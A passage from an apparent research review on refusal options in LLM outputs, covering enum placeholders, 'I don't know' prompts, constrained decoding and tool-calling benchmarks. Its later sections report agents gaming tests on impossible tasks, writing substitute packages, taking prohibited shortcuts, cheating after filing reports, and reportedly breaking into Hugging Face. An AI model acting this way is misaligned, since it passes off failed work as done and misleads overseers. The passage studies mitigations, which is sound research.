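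This is an instruction, so it doesn't show what models do without one. It makes sense for a benchmark because Feng and colleagues used the same rules to build their reference answers, which gives each unreadable field one expected output that a program can check. A model that returns the first enum value for such a field gets credit for a match.

In a working database, the same convention would create false records. Suppose a schema lists an invoice's status as "paid", "unpaid" or "disputed", in that order. Of 1,000 invoices, 800 state their status, and 400 of those are paid. The model records the other 200 as "paid" because that option comes first. The database now shows 600 paid invoices, but a third of them never stated a status. If a developer later sorts the list alphabetically, "disputed" comes first, and the model would record the next 200 invoices without a stated status as "disputed".

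A placeholder does more harm when it looks like a real value. Someone who sees an invoice dated 1970 will suspect a problem, and a program can filter out "#". But "paid", "false" and 0 are legitimate values, so nothing in the record distinguishes a placeholder from a fact. If 800 invoices average €500 and the model records 0 for another 200 with unreadable totals, the average drops to €400.

In their prompt, Feng and colleagues also instruct the model never to hallucinate values, and the placeholders are meant to help prevent this. But placeholders for enums introduce made-up values, since "paid" is an unsupported claim when the invoice doesn't give a payment status. If the developer adds "not_stated" to the enum and makes it the default, the same rule produces a refusal.

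### "Other" and "not stated" mean different things

A refusal value should have one meaning. Null in a discount field could mean that the invoice grants no discount, that it does not mention discounts, or that the model could not read the line. An accountant might treat the first as settled and want to check the other two. The text "not stated" is clearer, but a date or number field can't hold it unless the schema also allows text. In a free-text field, a program may process it as a real value, for example by printing it as the recipient's name on a letter.

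The same problem arises with a fixed list of answers. Suppose the payment method field lists "card" and "bank_transfer". If the invoice specifies a cheque, the right choice is "other" or "none of the above", which is still an answer because the invoice states the method and the list omits it. If the invoice does not mention payment, the right choice is "not_stated". A developer who offers only "other" for both cases can't tell whether to lengthen the list or look for another document.

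When abstaining is the only refusal option, as in the Arctic science test, a model has to use the same label whether it can't tell which answer is right or can tell that none of them is. The test did not include a separate "none of the above", so it can't show whether models would have chosen that option more readily once the correct answer was gone.

One developer reported success with an "OTHER" category. The developer was sending the files of a codebase one at a time to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asking it to list any API definitions. (An API is a set of functions or addresses through which other programs can use a piece of software.) The model kept listing APIs for files that only tested or called them, however the developer worded the prompt. The developer then added an enum with the values "TEST", "API_USAGE", "API_DEFINITION", "DOCUMENTATION" and "OTHER", and kept only the results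 labelled "API_DEFINITION". These were exactly the files the developer wanted.

This is an anecdote about one codebase, without error counts, and it can't show that "OTHER" caused the improvement. The wrong results came from tests and calls, and the new list had a specific label for each, so the model may never have needed "OTHER". The change also gave the model a different task, since it now had to decide what kind of file it was reading, while a program discarded the unwanted results. Still, if a model keeps returning near misses, giving them their own label is easy to try.

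### Adding "I don't know"

Pramono and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,404 matched pairs of questions about videos from a physics simulator. Each pair has one answerable question, such as which way a seesaw tips, and one that can't be answered because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question is faulty, such as one about a ball of a color that does not appear. Many questions have only a few possible answers, but the models replied in free text. A panel of three language models, one of which was also among the sixteen tested, judged whether each reply was a refusal. The panel's instructions counted "neither" and "none of the above" as refusals too.

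The standard prompt did not mention refusing. A second prompt added an instruction not to guess and to respond "I don't know" if there was insufficient evidence. The table shows the percentages for seven of the sixteen models under each prompt.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 → 83 | 1.5 → 4.2 | 72 → 72 |
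| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 → 78 | 1.5 → 4.3 | 63 → 65 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 9 → 57 | 0.4 → 1.9 | 69 → 70 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3 → 34 | 0.1 → 0.9 | 65 → 66 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28 → 39 | 1.1 → 8.9 | 54 → 52 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 → 76 | 2.8 → 25.6 | 47 → 46 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 35 → 46 | 9.6 → 12.7 | 35 → 33 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the missed-refusal rate fell from 70% to 17%, while false refusals rose by less than three points. Small models improved less or had larger increases in false refusals. Gemma 4 E4B refused a quarter of the answerable questions, but its accuracy fell by only one point, so most of the new refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers. The actual drop in accuracy may be larger, because Pramono and colleagues told the judges to credit a correct answer that appeared in a model's reasoning even if the reply went on to call the question unanswerable.

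In TRAPSBench, false refusals rose by less than eight points in every model except Gemma. By comparison, an earlier study found that abstention rose by 34.5 points after an "Unknown" option was added to answerable questions. One possible reason for the difference is that Pramono and colleagues' instruction states when to refuse, while a bare option on a list only makes refusing possible. But the two studies used different models and questions, and TRAPSBench did not test "I don't know" as a value in an enum.

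It did test JSON, in a third prompt that asked for an object with a reason and a final answer, both as text, and again did not mention refusing. In fifteen of the sixteen models, the share of unanswerable questions refused changed by between −2 and +7 points compared with the standard prompt. Only LLaVA's fell sharply, from 35% to 15%. So in most models, JSON had little effect on refusals when the answer field could hold any text, which fits PhantomFill's contrast between free text and enums.

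With the standard prompt, the typical model refused faulty questions about four times as often as questions whose answer was missing from the video. A blank on an invoice is more like the missing video evidence, because the prompt contains no sign of it. Tests that use obviously faulty questions may therefore overstate how often a model will write "not stated" on real documents.

Pramono and colleagues also looked for the cause inside three open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers to tell answerable cases from unanswerable ones using the models' internal activations, and tested each classifier on a different kind of case. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the classifiers scored between 0.57 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average barely changed when the researchers included only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway. The activations therefore often contained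 a sign that evidence was missing, even when the reply did not reflect this.

They then added this signal to Qwen's activations while it answered answerable questions. Its refusals rose from 11% to 54% under the prompt that allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt. In Qwen, permission to say "I don't know" seems to let an existing signal affect the reply. This explanation does not hold for every model, since adding the signal to LLaVA raised refusals to about 50% under either prompt, and Gemma fell in between.

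## What happens to refusals when the format is enforced during generation?

Enforcing a format during generation can make a model refuse less often, even when the format includes a refusal value. In *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), Lee had small models choose from a list of tools that always included "None" and found that constrained decoding lowered the share of correct refusals by up to 29.5 percentage points. Other studies found that enforcement lowers accuracy only slightly or even improves it, but they used tasks where refusing is never the right answer, so their findings don't contradict Lee's.

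### From the model's probabilities to the enforced ones

The mask that constrained decoding applies at each step sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. (In the definition in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), the mask sets the token's raw score to minus infinity, which comes to the same thing.) The decoder then renormalizes, dividing the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again. If *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for an allowed token *v*, and *F* is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is:

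*p′*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / *F*

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls *F* the "feasible mass". Each allowed token's probability is divided by the same *F*, so the ratios between these probabilities don't change.

In this invented example, an application asks a model how people reacted to a post, but the input contains no replies. The model tends to explain in prose that there are no replies. For simplicity, each possible value is a single token.

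| Next token | Model's own probability | Masked, without a refusal value | Masked, with a refusal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a prose refusal | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| "mixed" | 0.05 | 62.5% | 45.5% |
| "negative" | 0.02 | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| "positive" | 0.01 | 12.5% | 9.1% |
| "insufficient_evidence" | 0.03 | 0 | 27.3% |

Without the refusal value, the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.08, so the probability of "mixed" rises to 0.05 / 0.08, or 62.5%. Adding the refusal value raises that total, *F*, to 0.11. The refusal value then gets 0.03 / 0.11, or about 27%, and "mixed" is still the most likely value at about 45%.

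Without a mask, this model would refuse 92% of the time, nearly always in prose. With the mask, it refuses 27% of the time, although a refusal is still allowed. The mask works on tokens, regardless of meaning, so the prose refusal's probability of 0.89 doesn't all go to the refusal value. It is shared among all the allowed tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already had. Many systems also use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so this model would write "mixed" every time instead of refusing. Something similar may have happened in PhantomFill's decoder-enforced condition, where Usman found that five open-weight models never used the refusal value in the three main fields.

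It helps to make the refusal value more probable before the mask applies. For example, if a clearer prompt led the model to write "insufficient_evidence" in a tenth of the cases where it would have refused in prose, the value's probability would rise from 0.03 to 0.119. Masking would then raise it to about 0.6, making it the most likely output.

Reddy and colleagues measure how much the mask changes the model's probabilities as log(1/*F*), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. This is 3.2 bits in the example, but would be 0.07 bits if *F* were 0.95. The amounts add up over the steps of an output. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the same measure but notes that, with greedy decoding, it is a diagnostic and can't guarantee what happens to each output. The measure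 also doesn't show which meaning lost probability. If the forbidden 0.89 had been on a polite opening such as "Sure, here is the result", the divergence would still be 3.2 bits, but no refusal would have been lost.

### Outputs of more than one token

In the example, the prose refusal and the four values are alternatives for the same token, which is realistic when the output is a bare label. In JSON, the mask rules out the prose refusal at the opening brace, several tokens before the model reaches the sentiment field. From then on the model is continuing a partial JSON object, and its probabilities for the field's value may differ from those it had at the start.

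Reddy and colleagues give an arithmetic example of how enforcing a format can go wrong. They asked a model to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and enforced a JSON object with a single answer field. The feasible mass was near zero for the first tokens and stayed below 0.53 throughout. The model answered 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1, instead of 14, the value of *x*. Forcing the model to write braces may be only part of the reason for the error, because the JSON also left no room for working.

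Masking can also change how often a model refuses because a refusal value usually takes several tokens. *Attention Meets Reachability* notes that masking step by step can give different probabilities from generating freely and keeping only the valid outputs. Suppose "insufficient_evidence" takes two tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.03 and would follow it with the second a third of the time, while the other valid answers take one token each and have a total probability of 0.08. If the system generated freely and kept only valid outputs, 0.01 / 0.09, or 11%, of them would be refusals. Masking raises this to 0.03 / 0.11, or 27%, because the decoder forces the second token once the first is there. If an ordinary label instead began with a token that the model usually continues in some other way, masking would favor answering. Two refusal values with the same meaning can therefore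 perform differently under the same mask.

### Choosing a tool when "None" is allowed

Lee's experiment comes closest to testing the invented example on real models. It uses MetaTool, a benchmark in which a model must pick the right tool for a user's request. Each of 200 requests appears twice, once with ten tools that include the right one and once with ten other tools, where the correct answer is "None". The prompt tells the model to return "None" if no tool applies.

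Lee ran three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on every item in English and Korean, using greedy decoding. Only the user's request was in Korean, and the rest of the prompt stayed in English. The three conditions used the same prompt:

- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **One line:** generation stopped at the first line break, but the model could write anything before that.
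- **Masked:** the model had one line, and the decoder allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

A format also determines where the output ends, so a difference between free and masked generation could come partly from cutting the answer short. The one-line condition separates that effect from the effect of the mask. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each half of the test.

| Model | "None" correct: free | One line | Masked | Tool correct: free | One line | Masked |
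|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

Correct refusals fell by 8.8 to 29.5 points in four of the six rows when generation was masked rather than free. In the other two rows, the change was within the margin of error. For the smallest model in English, the missed-refusal rate with masking was 64.5%, because every output other than "None" named a tool that didn't fit. In free generation, 35% of its answers were wrong, but some of those were unreadable, and a program would have detected that they gave it no tool to call.

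For requests that need a tool, enforcement improved the choice of tool in every row, by 10 to 63 points. The 4B model gained the most, partly because its unconstrained answers often named several tools, which Lee scored as wrong. Averaged over both halves of the test and all six rows, accuracy rose by 7.7 points, but an average like this can hide a drop in correct refusals. For the 4B model in English, overall accuracy rose by 25.4 points while correct refusals fell by 8.8 points.

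### What the mask repaired and what it broke

Stopping early and masking can have large effects that nearly cancel out. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at the first line lowered correct refusals by 20.0 points and masking raised them by 19.5, for a net change of −0.5. In English, stopping early lowered the same model's correct refusals by 6.0 points, and masking lowered them by another 23.5.

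To see where the mask helped, Lee looked at the 698 cases across all six rows in which the one-line answer was wrong and the masked answer was a correct "None". In 545 of them, the one-line answer contained neither a tool name nor "None". In no case had the model made the right decision in a form that the scoring rules rejected. Lee concludes that the mask makes outputs readable but doesn't change the model's judgment.

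The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because an unreadable output doesn't show which option the model would have picked if forced to. For the smallest model in Korean, the mask turned 330 of 560 wrong one-line answers into a correct "None". Picking at random from eleven options would have produced about 51, so the model's probabilities did lean towards "None". But the model may have been copying its prompt, since every prompt whose answer was "None" also contained two worked examples with that answer, and the prompts that needed a tool contained no such examples.

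The mask also broke more refusals than it repaired. Lee's accuracy figures imply that about 1,180 correct one-line refusals turned into tool names, compared with the 698 repairs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the mask should not change a free answer made up entirely of allowed tokens, apart from ties and small numerical differences. "None" was allowed, so nearly all of the broken refusals must have contained something the mask forbade, such as a quotation mark or an introductory phrase before "None". With that token blocked, the most probable allowed token was the start of a tool name, as in the invented example.

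Lee's measurements partly support this explanation. For the 1.7B and 4B models, refusals were more likely to break when the mask removed more of the first token's probability. With the 4B model in English, at most 9% of refusals broke where the mask removed less than 0.13, compared with 71% in the group where it removed the most, though that group has only 35 trials. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

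The 1.7B model in English lost 14% of refusals even where the mask seemed to remove almost nothing. A possible reason is that Lee's measure counts "None" as allowed with or without a leading space, while the actual grammar may accept only one of these forms and so block some models' refusals.

Among requests that a model had refused correctly in both languages, the mask broke more English refusals than Korean ones in the smallest and largest models, with no clear difference in the middle one. Lee had expected more Korean refusals to break, because the mask removed more probability for Korean requests in all three models. The amount of probability removed is therefore a poor guide on its own, since the outcome also depends on which allowed token is the next most likely.

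### How far the result carries

Lee tested very small models and, unusually, gave them prompts as plain text to continue, without the chat format Qwen3 was trained to use. In a side test without the mask, switching to the chat format cut unreadable outputs from between 9% and 65% to below 2%. It also raised the median first-token probability that the mask would have removed to at least 0.85 in every row. In an ordinary chat application, the mask would therefore have fewer outputs to repair and more probability to remove, which suggests a worse tradeoff than in the main test. Lee did not run the masked condition in the chat format, so this is a guess.

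The table has other limitations. The right tool was always listed first, so the absolute scores for tool choice are hard to interpret, though the order was the same in all three conditions. The two lists for each request contained different tools, so one list may have had more tempting wrong options. All runs used the same software setup, and other decoders may behave differently.

Lee also compared masked and one-line refusals in sixteen models, including the original three. The mask helped more in models that got more wrong without it, and whether those errors were unreadable outputs or readable wrong answers made no measurable difference. This fits a simpler explanation than repair, which is that models with low scores have more room to improve. The count of 698 cases doesn't depend on this comparison, so it still describes what the mask fixed.

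The drop in refusals is unlikely to be specific to Lee's setup, since *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) also reported a drop, from 83.6% to 60.9%, for Qwen2.5-3B on the same benchmark.

### Why other studies find enforcement cheap

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect on accuracy of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. (This is Ivan Yee Lee, not Janghoon Lee, the author of the tool experiment.) They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and required answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it when the prompt only asked for the format. Three newer closed models lost almost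 no accuracy when asked for a format.

The schemas Lee and colleagues used had a field for reasoning and a field for the answer. A mask that enforces such a schema mostly determines where the braces and quotation marks go, so the model can still write the answer it would have given without the mask. A list of permitted tools, however, restricts the answers themselves. Lee and colleagues recognize this difference and say that their results should not be extended to function calling. The tool experiment was designed to fill that gap.

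Even in their tests, enforcement could lower scores substantially. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, but little when the prompt only asked for it. With enforcement, the model filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." They suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to produce enforced JSON and that this training did not carry over to other formats.

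Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that enforcement can't reduce accuracy if the correct answer is allowed. The proof is short. An output's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The mask divides each of these by the feasible mass at that step, so for a correct answer *Y*:

*P′*(*Y*) = *P*(*Y*) / (*F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*ₜ)

No *F* is larger than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can only rise or stay the same.

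The invented example is consistent with this rule. The exact text "insufficient_evidence" rises from 3% to 27%, but correct refusals fall from 92% to 27% because the mask forbids prose refusals, which were also correct. The proof applies only if the format allows every wording that would have counted as correct. Nguyen and colleagues write that if a developer would accept JSON wrapped in Markdown code marks, the schema must allow it for the proof to hold. This problem is especially likely with refusals because a model can word them in many ways and a schema usually allows only one.

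The fair comparison depends on the application. If its parser would have rejected a prose refusal, only the exact refusal value was usable, and the mask raised the rate of usable refusals from 3% to 27%. But the mask also replaced most of the parser errors, which the application could detect, with valid-looking answers that report a sentiment nobody expressed.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on arithmetic, competition mathematics and a puzzle that involves listing the last letter of each of several names. They enforced the format and also ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters for four names. With the prompt held constant, these constraints kept accuracy the same or improved it in nearly every comparison. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on arithmetic in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% because enforcement repaired its outputs, as in Lee's experiment.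 Without enforcement, a parser could read almost none of them.

The two studies also agree on questions that have an answer. In Lee's test, the mask raised accuracy in all six rows when one of the listed tools was right, as Nguyen and colleagues would predict. Their results don't extend to unanswerable questions. For the competition problems, for instance, they allowed only whole numbers from 0 to 999. This is harmless when every problem has a solution in that range, but, like a required field without a refusal value, it would force the model to give a number for a problem with missing information.

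One of their smaller tests suggests that models often pick a word with a similar meaning when they can't use their preferred one. They asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder forbade both words and allowed only five alternatives for each, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, to between 76% and 86%. The test included no refusals, though, and it gave both labels the same number of alternatives, whereas a format typically has one refusal value and several ordinary answers.

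### Writing freely before filling in the form

If the mask reduces accuracy by cutting off what the model was about to write, one remedy is to let the model write freely first. Reddy and colleagues have the model produce an unrestricted draft, then enforce the format on a final answer generated with the draft in context. On school arithmetic in JSON, this raised a 1B model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. In the equation example, the model's answer changed from 27 to the correct 14. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tried a similar approach with two calls to the model. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, while token use roughly doubled.

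The same approach might preserve refusals. If the draft notes that the post came without replies, "insufficient_evidence" fits the sentiment field, and its probability before masking should be much higher than 0.03. However, none of these studies tested this on unanswerable questions. Barali and Paudel's results are a reason for caution, since the model they tested overfilled lists more often when it reasoned first, even though its reasoning usually mentioned the shortage. A draft also can't help if the schema has no refusal value, because the second step would still have to produce one of the permitted answers, even if the draft noted that evidence was missing.

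## Does a refusal option help when models call tools and carry out tasks?

A refusal option can greatly reduce fabrication in tool use and longer tasks, but it usually works best with an explicit rule about when to use it. When coding agents could flag an impossible task and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. In a later experiment, two newer models never used a similar option until their instructions said more about what they must not do.

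### Four responses to one booking request

A tool is a function that a model can have an application run, such as a search or a booking. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the application runs the tool and returns the result. An agent is a model that works through a task in many such steps. In these settings, a model can fabricate by inventing an argument, calling a tool that doesn't do what the user asked, or claiming success on a task that can't be done.

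Suppose a customer writes to an assistant, "Please book a table at Marlow's for our team on Friday at seven." The right response depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Right response | Likely result if the model must call a tool |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier message gives the team's size as six | Call the booking tool | The same call |
| Nobody has said how many people are coming | Ask for the number | A booking for an invented number |
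| The only tool looks up opening hours | Say that no tool can make the booking | A useless search |
| The team has 40 people, and staff must approve large groups | Hand over to a person | A booking that nobody approved |

Some interfaces let a developer require a tool call in every reply, which saves the program from having to interpret prose. If booking is the only tool, this setting removes the last three responses. In the second case, the model might write:

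```
book_table({ "restaurant": "Marlow's", "day": "Friday",
             "time": "19:00", "party_size": 4 })
```

The call is valid, and the restaurant would reserve a table for four. A developer can keep the requirement and still allow the other responses by making them tools too, such as "ask_customer", "no_suitable_tool" and "hand_over". The model may still not choose them. The small models in Lee's experiment often didn't choose "None" under enforced decoding.

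### Calling a tool when none fits

The best-known test of tool calling is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Its irrelevance items offer the model only functions that don't fit the request. The documentation for EvalScope, a program that runs the test, lists 1,124 of them among 5,106 items (*bfcl v4*). According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), a model passes if it explains that no function applies or simply replies without a call. Under that rule, a model with no booking tool would pass even if it falsely claimed to have booked a table.

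Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built *When2Call* to close this gap. Each of its 3,652 questions has four possible responses: call a tool, ask for missing information, say that the question can't be answered, or answer directly. There is no option to hand over to a person. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. To create questions with missing information, they removed one required value from a BFCL request. For the unanswerable questions, they had a model write a request that was related to the tool but beyond what the tool could do.

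GPT-4o chose correctly on 61.3% of the When2Call questions it received, compared with 83.8% of BFCL's irrelevance items. When a question came with no tools, it still chose to call one 26% of the time, though it was tested on only 18 such questions. On a larger set of these questions, the open-weight models Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B chose a tool call 23% and 57% of the time, respectively. Many models that avoided a wrong call still chose the wrong alternative. Qwen models, for instance, rarely said they couldn't answer and instead answered directly or asked for more information.

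These models date from 2024, but some newer systems also have trouble declining. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98.4% accuracy at choosing the right function but only 52% at judging whether any function applied, on 100 cases. A confidence threshold would not fully solve this, because the incorrect calls had an average confidence of 0.78. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) had more success using a second model to review each call before the application ran it. This raised the score on irrelevance items from 84.9% to 89.6%, and the best configuration reached 91.0%.

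Developers learn little from a model's overall BFCL score about whether it can recognize when no available tool fits a request. The irrelevance category, which tests this ability, counts for 10% of the total in the current version, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks the leaderboard.

### Declining when a tool was needed

The opposite error is to make no call when one of the tools fits, which BFCL measures with its relevance items. *Hammer* (2024) reproduces the September 2024 leaderboard, where the balance between the two errors varied widely by model. An early-2024 version of GPT-4 made a call on 97.6% of the relevance items but declined on only 61.4% of the irrelevance items, so its false-refusal rate was about 2% and its missed-refusal rate was about 39%. GPT-4o mini scored 80.5% and 79.2%, so both of its error rates were about 20%.

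The relevance scores are imprecise because they appear to rest on few items. All the relevance scores in *Hammer*'s copy are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test had 41 relevance items and that the two models differed on seven of them. The current version appears to have even fewer. In *TOUMAII* (2026), training a small model, Granite 4.1 3B, on examples of tool use raised its relevance score from 81.25% (13/16) to 87.5% (14/16), which may be a difference of one item. Its irrelevance score fell from 76% to between 66% and 69%, which is much firmer evidence because that test has over a thousand items.

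A better check for false refusals is whether the model still makes correct calls on BFCL's other items. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that training raised a model's score on one set of irrelevance items by 7 points but lowered its accuracy on requests that needed a call by 57 points. With cleaner training data, the model recovered nearly all of that accuracy, but its irrelevance score fell from 88.8% to 75.0%, lower than before training.

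Ross and colleagues show that training can make a model better at holding back when no tool fits without making it worse at calling a tool when one is needed. Adding When2Call examples to the ordinary training of an 8B model raised its irrelevance score from 36.3% to 61.0%, but lowered its accuracy on requests that needed a call from 62.2% to 57.5%. Preference training, which shows the model a right and a wrong response to the same request, raised the irrelevance score to 78.1% and kept accuracy on requests that needed a call at 62.5%. A 4B model given the same preference training still lost about four points on those requests.

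### An exit from impossible tasks

In a longer task, the model may discover only after many steps that it can't succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In one of these benchmarks, SWE-bench, agents try to fix faults in real software. In its "conflicting" version, the tests also contradict each other. Agents were told to give the instructions priority over the tests, so any agent that passed had broken the rules and presented an impossible task as done, which Zhong and colleagues call cheating.

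In the abort experiment, agents that found errors in the task could submit "flag_for_human_intervention", which ended the run immediately. This option reduced cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the tasks without the option and improved much less with it, though the experiment didn't establish why.

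The standard prompt already told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. But the software reported each failure and required agents to continue for a fixed number of turns, so agents that tried to stop were asked to try again. Averaged over all models, allowing repeated attempts raised honest passes on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. The abort option gave agents a way to follow the instruction to stop.

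A strict prompt can be enough for simple tasks. On short programming problems with conflicting tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% without an abort option. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change of wording reduced it only from 66% to 54%, and the abort option accounted for most of the improvement.

The exact rates depend partly on faulty test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark but left out 66 of its 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the changes had broken the test files. The faulty files matter less when comparing results with and without the option, as long as Zhong and colleagues used the same tasks for both.

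### Newer models and a reporting tool

The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while working on test tasks that were impossible as configured. Gomez (2026) notes in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four contributing patterns.

Gomez tested eight newer models on nine programming problems with faulty automatic checkers. Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, these problems could be solved, but the checker might reject a correct solution. In some runs the model got a tool for reporting problems to a human reviewer, in others it got a written policy against shortcuts, and in others it got both. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model took a prohibited shortcut, with 45 runs per cell. The last column shows how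 often the model filed a report when it had both the tool and the policy.

| Model | Neither | Tool only | Policy only | Both | Reports with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 38 | 31 | 24 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 | 29 | 31 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
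| Grok 4.5 | 38 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **All eight** | **23.6** | **15.0** | **9.7** | **5.3** | **26.4** |

The tool alone reduced shortcuts, but the policy alone reduced them more. The policy alone eliminated shortcuts in four models, while GPT-5.3 Codex and Grok 4.5 reached zero only with both. Gemini 3.5 Flash also took the fewest shortcuts with both, but it never filed a report in that condition, so its improvement may come from chance or from the wording of the prompt. The policy-only prompt instructed agents not to complete a task that conflicted with the policy. When agents also had the tool, the prompt instructed them to report the conflict and added that reporting would not count as failure. Gomez acknowledges that this difference may explain part of the effect.

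The 23.6% baseline is also higher than a typical model's would be, because Gomez left out six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, that took shortcuts in less than 8% of runs.

### The rule has to name the behavior

Matter (2026) tried the same reporting tool and policy on another kind of task in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University. Agents had to set up a software project that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. They could pass the project's tests only by cheating, usually by writing a substitute for the package. The table shows how many of 16 runs passed by cheating.

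| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule nor tool | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Gomez's policy | 16 | 16 |
| Gomez's policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy with an added ban on substitutes | 14 | 3 |
| The same policy and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Strict prompt adapted from ImpossibleBench | 3 | 0 |
| Strict prompt and reporting tool; a report ends the run | 0 | 0 |

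Neither model used the reporting tool when it came without a policy. The policy alone had eliminated shortcuts for Luna in Gomez's experiment, but it made no difference here, probably because it did not mention substitute packages. After Matter added a ban on substitute packages, Luna took shortcuts in only three runs. Qwen improved only when it had both the ban and the tool.

This experiment comes close to testing the combination missing from Usman's PhantomFill, which tested an instruction and refusal values only separately. For Qwen, the ban alone prevented cheating in two of 16 runs, the tool alone in none, and the two together in 14. The prompt with both also told the agent to report conflicts, so some of the effect may again come from wording. The samples are small, with two impossible projects and eight runs of each per condition.

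The effect also depends on how an application presents the option. Matter added the last combination in the table to two existing setup agents, SetupX and Repo2Run, both running Qwen. When reporting was one more text command, SetupX cheated in 7 of 16 runs and Repo2Run in all 16. When Matter turned every action, including reporting, into a proper tool call, SetupX stopped cheating, but Repo2Run still cheated in 13 runs. Repo2Run's prompt stressed passing the tests, and the software repeated this after every step. Its cheating fell to zero only after Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder.

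### Stopping, reporting and checking

An agent that recognizes an impossible task may keep working on it indefinitely, whereas a model filling in a form finishes whether or not it enters a null. With the strict prompt alone, Qwen wrote a substitute in only 3 of Matter's 16 runs and kept going to the 60-step limit in the other 13. With a reporting tool that ended the run, 15 of the 16 runs ended in a report. The drop in substitutes from three runs to none could be chance, so the clearer benefit was that the agent stopped.

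Ending the run immediately also prevents an agent from filing a report and then cheating anyway. Matter added the automatic stop because some agents kept working after reporting a problem. In Gomez's experiment, reports did not end the run. Agents with only the tool took a shortcut in two of the 59 runs in which they filed a report, while agents that also had the policy took none in 95 such runs. However, when Gemini 3.1 Pro had both the tool and the policy, it still submitted a correct solution in 10 of the 24 runs in which it filed a report. An automatic stop might have lost those solutions.

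A developer can check a report against the task, for example by rerunning the disputed test or trying to install the missing package. Gomez used GPT-4o to compare the reports with a list of the known faults. In 153 of 154 cases, the report identified the actual fault. Such a report can lead to a repair that would help every later run of the same task.

### The effect on solvable tasks

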